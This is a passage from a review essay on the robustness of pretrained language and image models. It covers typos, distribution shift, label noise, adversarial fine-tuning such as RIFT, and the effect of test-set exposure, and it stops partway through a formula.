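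The LSTM's disadvantage depends a lot on the shift. It lost almost no accuracy between restaurant types, and it lost as many points as BERT-large between short and long film reviews. Comparing models on a single test set is more informative, because some test sets are harder than others. On long film reviews, the LSTM scored 91.3% and BERT-base 91.8% after training on long reviews, but 82.1% and 87.5% after training on short ones. Training on short reviews therefore lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 9.2 points and BERT-base's by 4.3, although the two were almost equally accurate after training on long ones. This supports the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that pretrained models are not more robust merely because they are more accurate.

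Parameter count does not explain the pattern well, since BERT-large lost 24.7 points between headlines and news sentences while BERT-base lost 17.1.

Distillation, the process that produced DistilBERT, sometimes made the drop larger. When models trained on CNN articles were tested on the Daily Mail, DistilBERT's reading comprehension accuracy fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, and BERT-base's fell from 53.2% to 46.7%. Both fell mostly because the Daily Mail questions were harder. A DistilBERT trained on the Daily Mail got only 36.7% of the same questions right, so training on CNN instead lowered DistilBERT's accuracy by about 2 points. It lowered BERT-base's by 1.5.

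The evidence that more diverse text helps comes from RoBERTa. RoBERTa-large is the same size as BERT-large but was trained on much more text, which was also more varied. It lost less accuracy than BERT-large on seven of the eight shifts in similarity, film reviews and reading comprehension, but had no consistent advantage on restaurant reviews. RoBERTa's developers also changed other parts of the recipe, such as the length of training, so the comparison can't show whether the advantage came from the variety of the text, the amount of it, or the other changes.

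Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the amount of pretraining text cannot explain robustness by itself. The GloVe vectors came from about 840 billion tokens and BERT from about 3 billion, yet the models that used GloVe were less robust. A GloVe vector only summarises which words tend to appear near a given word, and it is the same in every sentence. The LSTM on top of it learns how words combine from the labelled examples alone. A model that can learn from whole sentences may still benefit from varied text. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the training task, such as filling in hidden words, may also be part of the explanation.

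### Misspelt text in translation

None of these shifts involves misspelling, where the coverage explanation's prediction is most obvious. Peters and Martins (2024) compared older and newer translation systems on misspelt text in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* They altered between 10% and 100% of the words in a set of test sentences by swapping two adjacent letters, dropping a letter, doubling a letter, or replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.

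OPUS, the oldest type of system, is a set of Transformers with 74 to 235 million parameters, each trained from scratch on one language pair. NLLB (3.3 billion parameters) is also a dedicated translation model, but it was trained on text in 202 languages. Tower (7 billion) is Llama 2, a general language model, with further training for translation. The fourth system is OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose design and training data are not public.

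The researchers scored translations with COMET, an automatic measure that compares each translation with the original sentence and a human reference. They then fitted a straight line to the loss as the share of altered words grew. The slope of the line estimates how many points a system would lose if every word contained an error. These are the results from English to French:

| | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
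|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on clean text | 87.7 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Points lost, swapped letters | 71.0 | 21.8 | 18.7 | 4.5 |
| Points lost, dropped letter | 64.3 | 21.6 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| Points lost, doubled letter | 47.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Points lost, neighbouring key | 73.4 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 8.2 |

The four systems score within about a point of each other on clean text, so different starting points can't explain the gaps in how much they lose. If one word in ten has swapped letters, the fitted line gives a loss of about 7 points for OPUS and less than half a point for GPT-3.5. OPUS lost the most for every language pair and type of error.

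OPUS is a Transformer and is still vulnerable to typos, so self-attention alone does not protect a model from them. The open systems, NLLB and Tower, use no technique aimed at robustness, so their greater robustness is a by-product of something else.

Broader training text could explain why the newer systems are more robust than OPUS, but so could other differences. The newer systems are at least 14 times larger and were trained on many languages. To test these two factors, Peters and Martins compared two multilingual models of similar size. NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters lost about as much as the 3.3-billion version, while M2M, an earlier model with 1.2 billion, lost nearly as much as OPUS. So neither size nor multilingual training is enough to make a model robust. The two models differ in their training data, but also in their tokenizers (the programs that split text into pieces) and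 the number of languages they cover. Peters and Martins do not claim to know which difference matters. The optimiser, the rule that updates a model's parameters during training, may also matter, since *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) links it to robustness.

Real misspellings are rarer than the errors in these tests. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that about 2% of the English words in one collection of Reddit posts are misspelt. They also translated social media posts, mostly from Twitter, along with versions corrected by human editors. From English to German, the estimated translation quality was lower for the original posts than for the corrected ones, by 6.5 points with OPUS, 2.7 with NLLB, 1.7 with Tower and 1.2 with GPT-3.5. The ranking is the same as for swapped letters, but the gaps are much smaller.

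Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, asked whether training on web text makes models robust to human spelling errors. They collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history in six languages and put them into three kinds of task. Nine models with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters lost between 2.3 and 4.3 points on average. The largest mT5 model, a multilingual Transformer from Google, lost the least, but the model families differ in too many ways to attribute this to its training text.

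Heavier noise still substantially lowers the scores of web-trained models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that a Gemma model's score on school mathematics problems fell from about 48 to 33 at a typo rate of 40%. RoBERTa's question-answering score fell by 8% when people retyped the questions without being allowed to correct their mistakes, according to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025).

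### What a typo does to the input

A typo can change how the tokenizer splits a word into tokens (whole words or pieces of words), so one wrong letter may alter several tokens. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "inspire" mistyped as "inspird", which BERT receives as "ins", "pi" and "rd".

A single keyboard typo in the word that most influenced BERT's answer lowered its accuracy on short film reviews from 92.9% to about 70%. Two recurrent classifiers did better on the same altered reviews. One that used GloVe vectors fell only from 85.4% to 79.0%, and with five typos per review its accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 53.6% for BERT.

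The test that makes the recurrent model look more robust was uneven. The program used BERT to choose the words and the typos, so the recurrent models were tested on errors chosen to target a different model. When the program picked words at random, one typo lowered BERT's accuracy by 6.8 points. The result fits the coverage explanation in one respect, because BERT was pretrained on books and encyclopedia articles, which contain few typos, and would have seen few misspellings like "inspird".

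Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, counted how many tokens changed after replacing characters with random ones or deleting words at the same rate. Character noise changed 4 to 10 times as many tokens as word deletion.

Part of this difference comes from how they matched the two kinds of noise. If 10% of characters change, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error (1 − 0.9⁵), whereas deleting 10% of words affects only 10% of them. Tao and colleagues report that changing one character alters 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and deleting one word alters 1.0 to 1.7, a ratio of roughly two or three to one.

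Character noise also lowered the models' scores more than missing words did. Tao and colleagues tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors so that similar meanings get similar vectors. At a 10% rate, the models kept 87–89% of their score when words were missing and 51–63% when characters were changed. Under character noise, the spread between models was 5.6% among those that shared the MiniLM tokenizer, against 14.2% for all nine. Models may therefore differ on typos because their tokenizers differ, even if their training text is equally broad.

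A model that reads single characters avoids the problem, since one typo changes only one token. Tao and colleagues gave such a model, CANINE, the same further training as BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Under 10% character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its score, while the others kept 49–55%. All four kept 85–90% when words were removed. CANINE's pretraining also differed, so its advantage under character noise may not be due to its tokenizer alone.

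*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) reports a similar advantage at up to 7 billion parameters for a design that builds word vectors from characters and matches ordinary models on clean tasks. *TokSuite* (2025) compared tokenizers and found that the ones that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to spelling noise, because a misspelling breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

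*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) kept the tokenizer and changed only how the model computes a token's vector, building it from the token's bytes (roughly, its letters). After one typo, the model's top prediction for the next token stayed the same 8.2 percentage points more often than in a model with ordinary vectors. The test used 110 pairs of prompts, so the gain amounts to nine pairs, and it covered only one trained copy of each model. If the gain is real, it came without broader training text.

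### Do models repair misspelt words?

The breadth of a model's pretraining text doesn't show how the model handles a word split into several tokens. Several studies have found that models combine these tokens into a representation of the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that the last token of a split word attended more to the word's earlier tokens in the first two layers, and that by the early to middle layers the whole word could usually be read from the vector at that position. For 23% of multi-token words, it could not be read at any layer, so this "inner lexicon" has gaps.

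*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes two stages in which a model rebuilds a word from its pieces. Attention gathers the pieces, then the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, retrieve a representation of the word. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found similar reconstruction when models received text one character at a time. These experiments mostly used correctly spelt words split into unusual pieces, which is an easier problem than a typo because all the letters are there.

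Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, studied typos. They gave a model a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked it for the word, "cygnet". They then inserted random characters into the definition, producing "a youneg s5wan". They also split the correct words into the same number of pieces, such as "y" and "oung", to separate the effect of the error from the effect of the extra tokens.

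Tsuji and colleagues looked for "typo neurons", internal values that were higher for misspelt words than for correct text, and set the top 0.5% of them to zero. With one typo per definition, the accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 86% to 73%, whereas removing random neurons had almost no effect. But removing the typo neurons also reduced its accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%. The neurons seem to matter about as much for ordinary text as for misspelt text, so the experiment does not reveal a separate mechanism for correcting typos. They suggest that the neurons also handle general grammar and word structure.

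Larger models did better with one typo. Gemma 2 scored 86% at 2 billion parameters, 93% at 9 billion and 95% at 27 billion. However, the researchers used the smallest model in each family to decide which words were most important and should be misspelled, which may have made the test harder for the small model than for the others. They also found that typo neurons were mostly in earlier layers in Gemma 2 than in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, but say they can't tell whether training data or training methods caused the difference.

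Some evidence suggests that a model's knowledge of spelling depends on the amount of pretraining text. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) trained a separate program to recover a token's spelling from its vector in RoBERTa. The program did better on tokens more frequent in the pretraining text. However, frequent tokens are also usually shorter, and short tokens are probably easier to spell.

### Changing the training text

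The most direct test of coverage is to change only the training text. Pan, Supryadi and Xiong (2023), in *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?*, did this for small translation models, although they added artificial noise rather than more varied natural text. They trained one model on clean translations from several languages into English, and another on the same sentences with random letter errors in 10% of the words of each French sentence. The table gives BLEU scores on test sentences with the same kind of letter errors.

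| Source language | Clean training | Errors in French training text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 24.2 | 37.9 | 13.7 |
| German | 23.8 | 26.2 | 2.4 |
| Spanish | 27.7 | 31.2 | 3.5 |
| Italian | 25.8 | 29.1 | 3.3 |

The score on clean French fell slightly, from 41.9 to 41.5. Most of the gain was specific to French, the language that had errors in training, as coverage predicts. But German, Spanish and Italian, in which the model had seen no errors, gained about a fifth to a quarter as much. This could be the beginning of a general ability to handle misspelling, or it could come from words and word-pieces that the languages share. In a second experiment with less closely related languages, training on French errors raised the Arabic score from 22.8 to 25.3 but the Chinese score only from 20.3 to 21.0. Chinese had little to gain, since the errors had lowered its score by less than a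 point.

Tao and colleagues found that training on noisy text helps general language models too. They measured how much a model's next-token probabilities differ after clean and noisy text, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69. Further training on noisy text reduced the average difference under 10% character noise from 0.30 to 0.17, but barely changed the difference under word deletion, which was already 0.17.

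Training on clean text can also improve robustness, which the coverage explanation does not predict. Tao and colleagues took eight pretrained Transformers whose scores fell at widely different rates when words were missing. They trained all eight on 50,000 sentence pairs without added noise, so that the models would give similar vectors to two sentences when one follows from the other. Afterwards the eight models' scores fell at nearly the same rate. Their pretraining text had not changed, so the new training task must have caused the improvement.

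Cleaning web text removes more than letter errors, and several recent studies compare cleaned with uncleaned text more broadly. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models trained on unfiltered web pages predicted text better than models trained on filtered ones if the models were large enough and trained for long enough. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), by contrast, small GPT-2 models did better on HellaSwag after researchers removed low-quality lines, even with up to 25% less text. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports that adding incorrect text to the training data made GPT-2 models only slightly worse at predicting clean text.

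These results are on ordinary text, so they don't show whether the uncleaned text made models better at reading typos. A much more relevant study would train one copy of a model on cleaned text and another on uncleaned text, then test both on misspelt input, but there does not seem to be a well-known one.

Filters can also reduce coverage of some varieties of a language. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American Language is often underrepresented in open pretraining collections, and noted that the block list for C4, a widely used collection, removes a disproportionate share of it. If coverage matters, models trained on such text should lose more accuracy when users write in African American Language.

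Image researchers have gone further in varying the training data directly. OpenAI's CLIP (2021), which learns to match images from the web with their captions, loses much less accuracy than ordinary classifiers on altered or unusual versions of ImageNet. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of this robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the training objective. To separate the effect of captions from that of variety, they recovered the original captions of many ImageNet photographs and trained on those. Variety was the main cause, and the other four contributed little or nothing.

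Varied training data might still have helped only because a large web collection contains near-copies of the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested this by removing images from CLIP-style training data until the remainder was no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training set is. The model retrained on this remainder was less accurate on some test sets, but its accuracy stayed high overall, so near-copies explain only part of the advantage. The equivalent test for a language model would be to retrain it without passages that resemble the test items and see whether it still copes with typos and new styles.

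## Does fine-tuning add robustness or remove it?

Researchers fine-tuned most of the pretrained models described so far before testing them, so the results reflect both pretraining and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can help a model use what it learned in pretraining, for instance by connecting its knowledge of words like "laughable" to the labels "positive" and "negative". It can also overwrite some of that knowledge, because it changes the parameters that store it. And it can teach the model to rely on a cue that happens to go with one label in a small dataset, or to memorise the labels of individual examples.

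Fine-tuning should usually help a model under perturbation when it carries over knowledge from pretraining, and should hurt when it overwrites that knowledge. Memorising individual examples may also hurt, depending on which examples the model stores.

### Rare examples that break a pattern

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, studied a shortcut in MNLI, where the label is usually entailment when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. For example, "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" entails "The doctor mentioned the manager". The HANS test set includes pairs that break this rule, such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists", which does not entail "The manager saw the tourists". HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gets about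 half the items right.

Tu and colleagues ran a similar test on paraphrases. The models trained on question pairs from the website Quora, in which two questions with the same words nearly always mean the same thing. The test set, PAWS, has pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The table shows accuracy in per cent. The figures for ESIM, the recurrent model, come from earlier papers.

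| Model | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining helps a lot on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. Tu and colleagues attribute the gain on HANS to a few training examples in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but the label is not entailment. Only 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs are of this kind.

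To test this, they ranked the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most overlap before fine-tuning. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, or about 25,000 pairs, most pretrained models were close to chance on HANS, as were the models trained from scratch. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. This suggests that pretraining makes a model better at learning from a few examples that word overlap is unreliable, rather than teaching it this directly. The removal left fewer counterexamples to the overlap rule, but it also made the rule more accurate on the remaining data, so fine-tuning favoured it more.

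Removing fewer examples gives cleaner evidence on the paraphrase task. Training BERT-base on several related datasets at once raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 rule-breaking pairs from the 364,000 Quora pairs lowered it to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it to 44.3%.

The Quora data contain 247 such pairs, yet pretraining alone doesn't help on PAWS. Tu and colleagues suggest that PAWS is harder to learn than HANS. When they trained models directly on HANS items, accuracy quickly reached 100%, but models trained on about 12,000 PAWS items had difficulty reaching 90%. PAWS sentences are also more than twice as long on average.

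Longer fine-tuning helped too. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs (passes over the training data), but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The model needed more than 15 epochs to fit the rule-breaking training pairs closely. Fitting a few unusual examples looks much like memorisation, but here it made the model more robust.

### Wrong labels in the training data

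Long training can also make a model learn mislabelled examples. Robustness to label noise differs from the kinds of robustness discussed so far because the errors are in the training labels and the test items are unaltered.

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, studied it in named entity recognition, where a model marks the words that name people, places and organisations. They randomly changed up to half of the training labels and followed BERT's progress through fine-tuning. They describe three phases:

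- fitting, when scores on the training data and on held-out data both rise quickly
- settling, when neither score changes much
- memorisation, when the model learns the wrong labels and its score on held-out data falls

On one dataset, BERT learned almost no new training examples in the third and fourth epochs. During this settling phase, it predicted the correct labels for mislabelled words, and 30% label noise lowered its held-out score by only 0.9%. More noise shortened the phase. A BERT with no pretraining had no settling phase and fitted the wrong labels steadily, so the resistance to noise seems to come from pretraining. But a pretrained image model began to memorise wrong labels immediately, so pretraining does not always have this effect.

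The same tendency makes BERT slow to learn rare labels. It needed about 25 examples of a type of name before it predicted that type at all, and about 100 before it predicted it well.

This makes it hard to get both kinds of robustness. Tänzer and colleagues could identify 95% or more of the wrong labels by finding examples that the model still fitted badly after four epochs. But in Tu and colleagues' experiments, models were also slow to fit the correct, rule-breaking pairs. Such a filter would probably remove many of them, and stopping early to avoid fitting the noise would leave the model worse on HANS.

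### A study with the opposite result

In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) tested ten models on sentiment classification (IMDB and SST-2). With 30% of the training labels flipped, Transformer accuracy fell from 94.25% to 80.39%, while LSTM accuracy fell only from 86.25% to 82.93%. They concluded that Transformers are less robust to noisy data.

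This comparison is misleading because the two Transformer figures come from different models. The first belongs to RoBERTa-large and the second to BERT-base, which had the best score of the three Transformers at that noise level. The paper also gives each model's maximum validation accuracy, where the Transformers do much better:

| Model | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 70% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
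| RoBERTa-large | 94.85% | 88.65% | 50.86% |
| BERT-large | 93.65% | 87.97% | 89.35% |
| BERT-base | 91.36% | 80.39% | 83.12% |
| LSTM with word2vec vectors | 86.25% | 82.93% | 83.09% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe vectors | 90.79% | 72.92% | 75.89% |
| Sum of word2vec vectors | 80.76% | 80.53% | 80.07% |

With 30% of labels flipped, the two large Transformers are 5 to 6 points more accurate than the LSTM. But they lose about 6 points of accuracy, while the LSTM loses about 3. They also keep less of their above-chance performance, 86% to 87% compared with the LSTM's 91%. In the paper's other set of results, RoBERTa-large falls to 69.75% and BERT-large to 72.47%. The paper doesn't explain why the two sets of results differ.

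Some of the variation must come from unstable training. With two classes, flipping 70% of the labels is the same problem as flipping 30%, with the label names swapped. Most models score about the same in both cases, but RoBERTa-large scores 88.65% in one and near chance in the other. The amount of noise can't explain the gap, so one training run probably failed.

The models may also have stopped training in different phases. If a model classifies 88% of reviews correctly and has memorised none of the flipped labels, it will match 0.88 × 0.7 + 0.12 × 0.3 ≈ 65% of the noisy training labels, so its training accuracy should be about 23 points below its validation accuracy. On IMDB, RoBERTa-large's training accuracy was 22.8 points below, which suggests that it had memorised almost none of the flipped labels. BERT-base's was only 0.7 points below, so it had probably memorised many. The convolutional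 network's training accuracy was 22.6 points above its validation accuracy, and it also lost the most accuracy of the models in the table.

These gaps fit the phases that Tänzer and colleagues describe. Both teams chose models by validation score, but Mishra and colleagues tuned the number of epochs only "lightly", and a settling phase is easy to miss on a new task.

The same level of noise also does more damage on some tasks than on others. At 30% noise, 70% of similar examples have the right label. With two labels, the other 30% all have the same wrong label, but with five equally common labels and evenly spread errors, each wrong label gets only 7.5%. This may be why *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) reports a drop of only about 10% in accuracy with 70% wrong labels. That result is presumably for news topics, because with two labels the wrong label would have been more common than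 the right one.

Mishra and colleagues' ranking also depends on their metric. At low noise levels, the metric divides the increase in noise by the fall in accuracy. A model that sums word2vec vectors loses 0.23 points at 30% noise, so it scores 30 / 0.23 ≈ 130, while RoBERTa-large scores 30 / 6.2 ≈ 5, even though RoBERTa-large is 8 points more accurate on the same noisy data. From 50% noise upwards, the metric instead divides the change in accuracy by the change in noise, and the final score averages the two kinds of ratio. I would give this ranking very little weight.

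I think Tänzer and colleagues are right that pretraining helps a model ignore random errors, at least if training stops in time. But "almost unaffected" is too strong for tasks with two labels, where even the better results show a loss of about 6 points.

Real labelling errors are also less random than flipped labels. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* found that BERT's performance on a Hausa dataset dropped by up to 35% when automatic labelling rules got half the labels wrong. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) notes that early stopping is enough against random noise, but that several standard remedies do not improve BERT's best performance when the errors depend on the text. If a rule labels every review containing "not" as negative, its mistakes form a pattern that a model that learns patterns quickly will also learn.

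According to *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), Li and Sen tested three families of fine-tuned language models on three tasks and found that wrong labels did more harm than grammatical errors or typos.

### Robustness that disappears during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured the effective robustness of image classifiers, meaning their accuracy on shifted data beyond what clean accuracy predicts, after every epoch of fine-tuning. In pretrained models, effective robustness rose until partway through fine-tuning and then declined, and on ImageNetV2 it had vanished by the end. Models trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any point.

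Even so, the models' accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted photographs rose throughout. For example, the baseline that the paper fits for ImageNetV2 predicts 57% accuracy on the shifted images for a model with 70% clean accuracy, and 69% for one with 80%. A model that scored 61% on the shifted images at the first point and 69% at the second would gain 8 points of accuracy and lose all 4 points of its effective robustness, but the later version would still be the better one to use.

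At its peak, one pretrained model correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet images that every ordinary model in the comparison got wrong, which suggests that the robust models had learned something the ordinary ones had not. By the end of fine-tuning, its pattern of right and wrong answers had become similar to that of ordinary models. Some effective robustness remained on two other test sets, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

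Andreassen and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning reduces effective robustness because the model forgets what it learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, while continuing to train it on some of the ImageNet images. This largely prevented forgetting. ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, whereas it fell to 39% without the extra images. But the model kept no more of its effective robustness than it did without them. Remembering the old task therefore isn't enough to preserve robustness, though the model could have lost something that ImageNet accuracy does not measure.

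HANS accuracy, by contrast, kept rising after MNLI accuracy had levelled off. HANS depends on a pattern that appears in only a small number of fine-tuning examples, so longer training gives the model more chance to learn it. The benefit in the image experiments seems to come from the pretraining data, and longer fine-tuning on a different dataset may weaken it. This explanation is tentative, because I don't know of a language experiment that tracks effective robustness through fine-tuning in the same way.

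### Adversarial fine-tuning

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that models forget more when they train on attacked examples. During adversarial fine-tuning, a program alters each training text to change the model's answer as much as possible, and the model learns to give the same answer to both versions. The altered texts are unlike the pretraining text, and this training usually takes several times as many steps as ordinary fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues found that the model's parameters moved steadily away from their pretrained values, and moved further when training put more weight on robustness.

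Their method, RIFT, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model for comparison. Among several texts with the same label, the fine-tuned model's vector for an altered text should match the frozen model's vector for the original of that text better than its vectors for the others. The full training loss is

L = L_task + α · L_info

where L_task rewards correct and stable answers, L_info penalises a poor match with the frozen model, and α sets how much the match counts. The L_info term also tends to spread the compared texts apart. If it compared texts with different labels, it would spread all the texts evenly, which works against the classifier's need to keep the labels in separate groups. Comparing only texts with the same label spreads them out within their own group.

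The table shows BERT's accuracy under two synonym attacks, a genetic search and PWWS, the attack by Ren and colleagues that produced the "laughable" review.

| Fine-tuning method | IMDB, genetic | IMDB, PWWS | SNLI, genetic | SNLI, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.1% | 40.7% | 40.1% | 19.4% |
| Adversarial | 74.8% | 68.3% | 75.7% | 72.9% |
| RIFT | 77.2% | 70.1% | 77.5% | 74.3% |

Adversarial fine-tuning adds between 28 and 54 points, and RIFT adds another 1 to 2. RIFT's gain is consistent across both attacks, both datasets and a second model (RoBERTa), so it is probably real. But its small size suggests either that forgetting explains only a small part of the remaining weakness or that RIFT prevents only a small part of the forgetting. A simpler remedy, penalising changes from the pretrained parameter values, did not help consistently. Another method, *ROSE* (2022), skips parameter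 updates that seem unreliable.

Adversarial fine-tuning substantially reduces clean accuracy. BERT fine-tuned this way classified 78.1% of unaltered IMDB reviews and 79.4% of unaltered SNLI pairs correctly. Jin and colleagues' ordinary BERT models reached 90.9% and 89.4%, although their training differed in other ways. RIFT raised the clean scores slightly, to 78.3% and 80.4%. Raising α too far reduced accuracy under attack, so some overwriting of pretrained features seems useful.

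The defence and the attacks also use similar synonym substitutions, so the results show robustness to a known kind of change and may not carry over to typos or paraphrases.

### Fragile features from pretraining

Preserving pretrained features is a good idea only if those features are robust. In *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) compared image classifiers trained from scratch with classifiers of the same design pretrained on ImageNet. They attacked each one with pixel changes too small for a person to notice easily.

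On CIFAR-10, the model trained from scratch and the pretrained model had almost the same clean accuracy, 95.4% and 95.5%. Under attack, the model trained from scratch still classified 57.3% of images correctly, and the pretrained one only 1.3%. When the researchers fine-tuned only the last layer, leaving the pretrained features unchanged, accuracy under attack was 0%. Full fine-tuning therefore removed only a little of the weakness.

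A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a model misclassify most images when added to them. One computed from the pretrained model also fooled the fine-tuned models but had little effect on models trained from scratch, so the fine-tuned models' weakness was attributed to pretraining. Their accuracy fell further when the new task was less like ImageNet.

Language models have not shown a comparable weakness. In the Yelp experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, no attack succeeded more often against the pretrained BERT than against the unpretrained one. However, that experiment was small, and pixel changes are a very different kind of attack from word swaps.

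### Fine-tuning more than once

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning on a related dataset before the target dataset makes a model more vulnerable to attack. They used three datasets of biased text, on hate speech, political bias and gender bias. Some models trained only on 600 examples from the target dataset, while others first trained on 12,000 examples from another. They then attacked all the models with TextFooler and a similar attack, using 1,000 test items per dataset.

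The extra training usually raised the attack success rate, even when it improved clean accuracy. On gender bias, GPT-2's clean accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, but the attack success rate rose from 39.7% to 47.8%, so its accuracy under attack fell from 46.0% to 41.3%. On hate speech, the attack success rate rose by less than a point, which could be due to chance.

| Model | Share of comparisons in which attacks succeeded more often after the extra training |
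|---|---|
| GPT-2, small / medium / large | 83% / 92% / 50% |
| BERT, base / large | 92% / 75% |
| RoBERTa, base / large | 100% / 67% |
| GPT-2 XL, with LoRA | 75% |
| Gemma 2B, with LoRA | 58% |
| Phi-2, with LoRA | 42% |

Larger models in the same family were usually less affected, though the medium GPT-2 is an exception. The three largest models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the pretrained parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The results were mixed, so keeping the pretrained parameters fixed did not reliably preserve robustness. Because only the largest models used LoRA, it is hard to separate its effect from that of size.

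Turbal and colleagues suggest forgetting and shortcuts as possible causes but do not test them. Their experiment also compares more fine-tuning with less, so it does not show whether a fine-tuned model is more or less robust than the same model without fine-tuning.

### Models that only receive a prompt

A model that works from a prompt isn't trained on labelled data for the task, so it can't memorise wrong labels or learn shortcuts from that data, and task training doesn't overwrite its pretrained features. But it has no training examples that contradict a shortcut, and the developer can't use adversarial fine-tuning to protect it against a known attack. Its answers may also depend more on how the instruction is worded.

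The closest experiment again comes from image models. Andreassen and colleagues took a classifier pretrained on a large set of labelled photographs and matched its categories to ImageNet's so they could test it without fine-tuning. It had about as much effective robustness as CLIP without fine-tuning, although its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. CLIP lost its effective robustness when researchers trained just a new final layer on ImageNet. A small amount of task training can therefore remove effective robustness, even when it leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

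A prompted model can be effectively robust and still be sensitive to changes in its input. Typos, padding and other harmless edits lowered the accuracy of the prompted language models that Romanou and colleagues tested.

Most language models that people prompt today have also had post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Post-training is a kind of fine-tuning, so it too could preserve or overwrite robust features. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares three methods on Llama models when 10% or 90% of the training data contain a misleading pattern. The methods are supervised fine-tuning on example answers; DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad.

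On one instruction-following task, average accuracy with DPO fell from 40.1% to 37.1% when the share of misleading data rose from 10% to 90%. At 90%, KTO averaged 39.9% and supervised fine-tuning 32.9%. But the KTO average combines scores from 33% to 45% across model sizes, with the smallest model scoring highest, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. On another instruction-following task, almost every model scored close to zero, so that task provides no evidence about robustness.

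## Does having seen the test items make a model look robust or brittle?

Exposure to the test items could make a model's accuracy drop smaller or larger, depending on whether the model can still recall the answers after the perturbation. If it still recognises an item after a few typos, it can give the stored answer and loses little accuracy. If it needs the exact original wording to retrieve the answer, the typos remove an advantage that models that never saw the items didn't have, so its accuracy can drop more than theirs.

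Suppose a model has seen 30% of the items in a test. On unaltered text, it gets 95% of the seen items and 60% of the unseen ones right, or 70.5% overall. Perturbing the text lowers its accuracy on unseen items to 45%. A second model is identical except that it has seen none of the items.

| | Seen items | Unseen items | Overall | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed model, clean | 95% | 60% | 70.5% | |
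| Perturbed, recognition survives | 90% | 45% | 58.5% | 12 points |
| Perturbed, recognition breaks | 50% | 45% | 46.5% | 24 points |
| Unexposed model, clean | | 60% | 60% | |
| Unexposed model, perturbed | | 45% | 45% | 15 points |

In general, if a share e of the items is seen, then

drop = e · D_seen + (1 − e) · D_unseen

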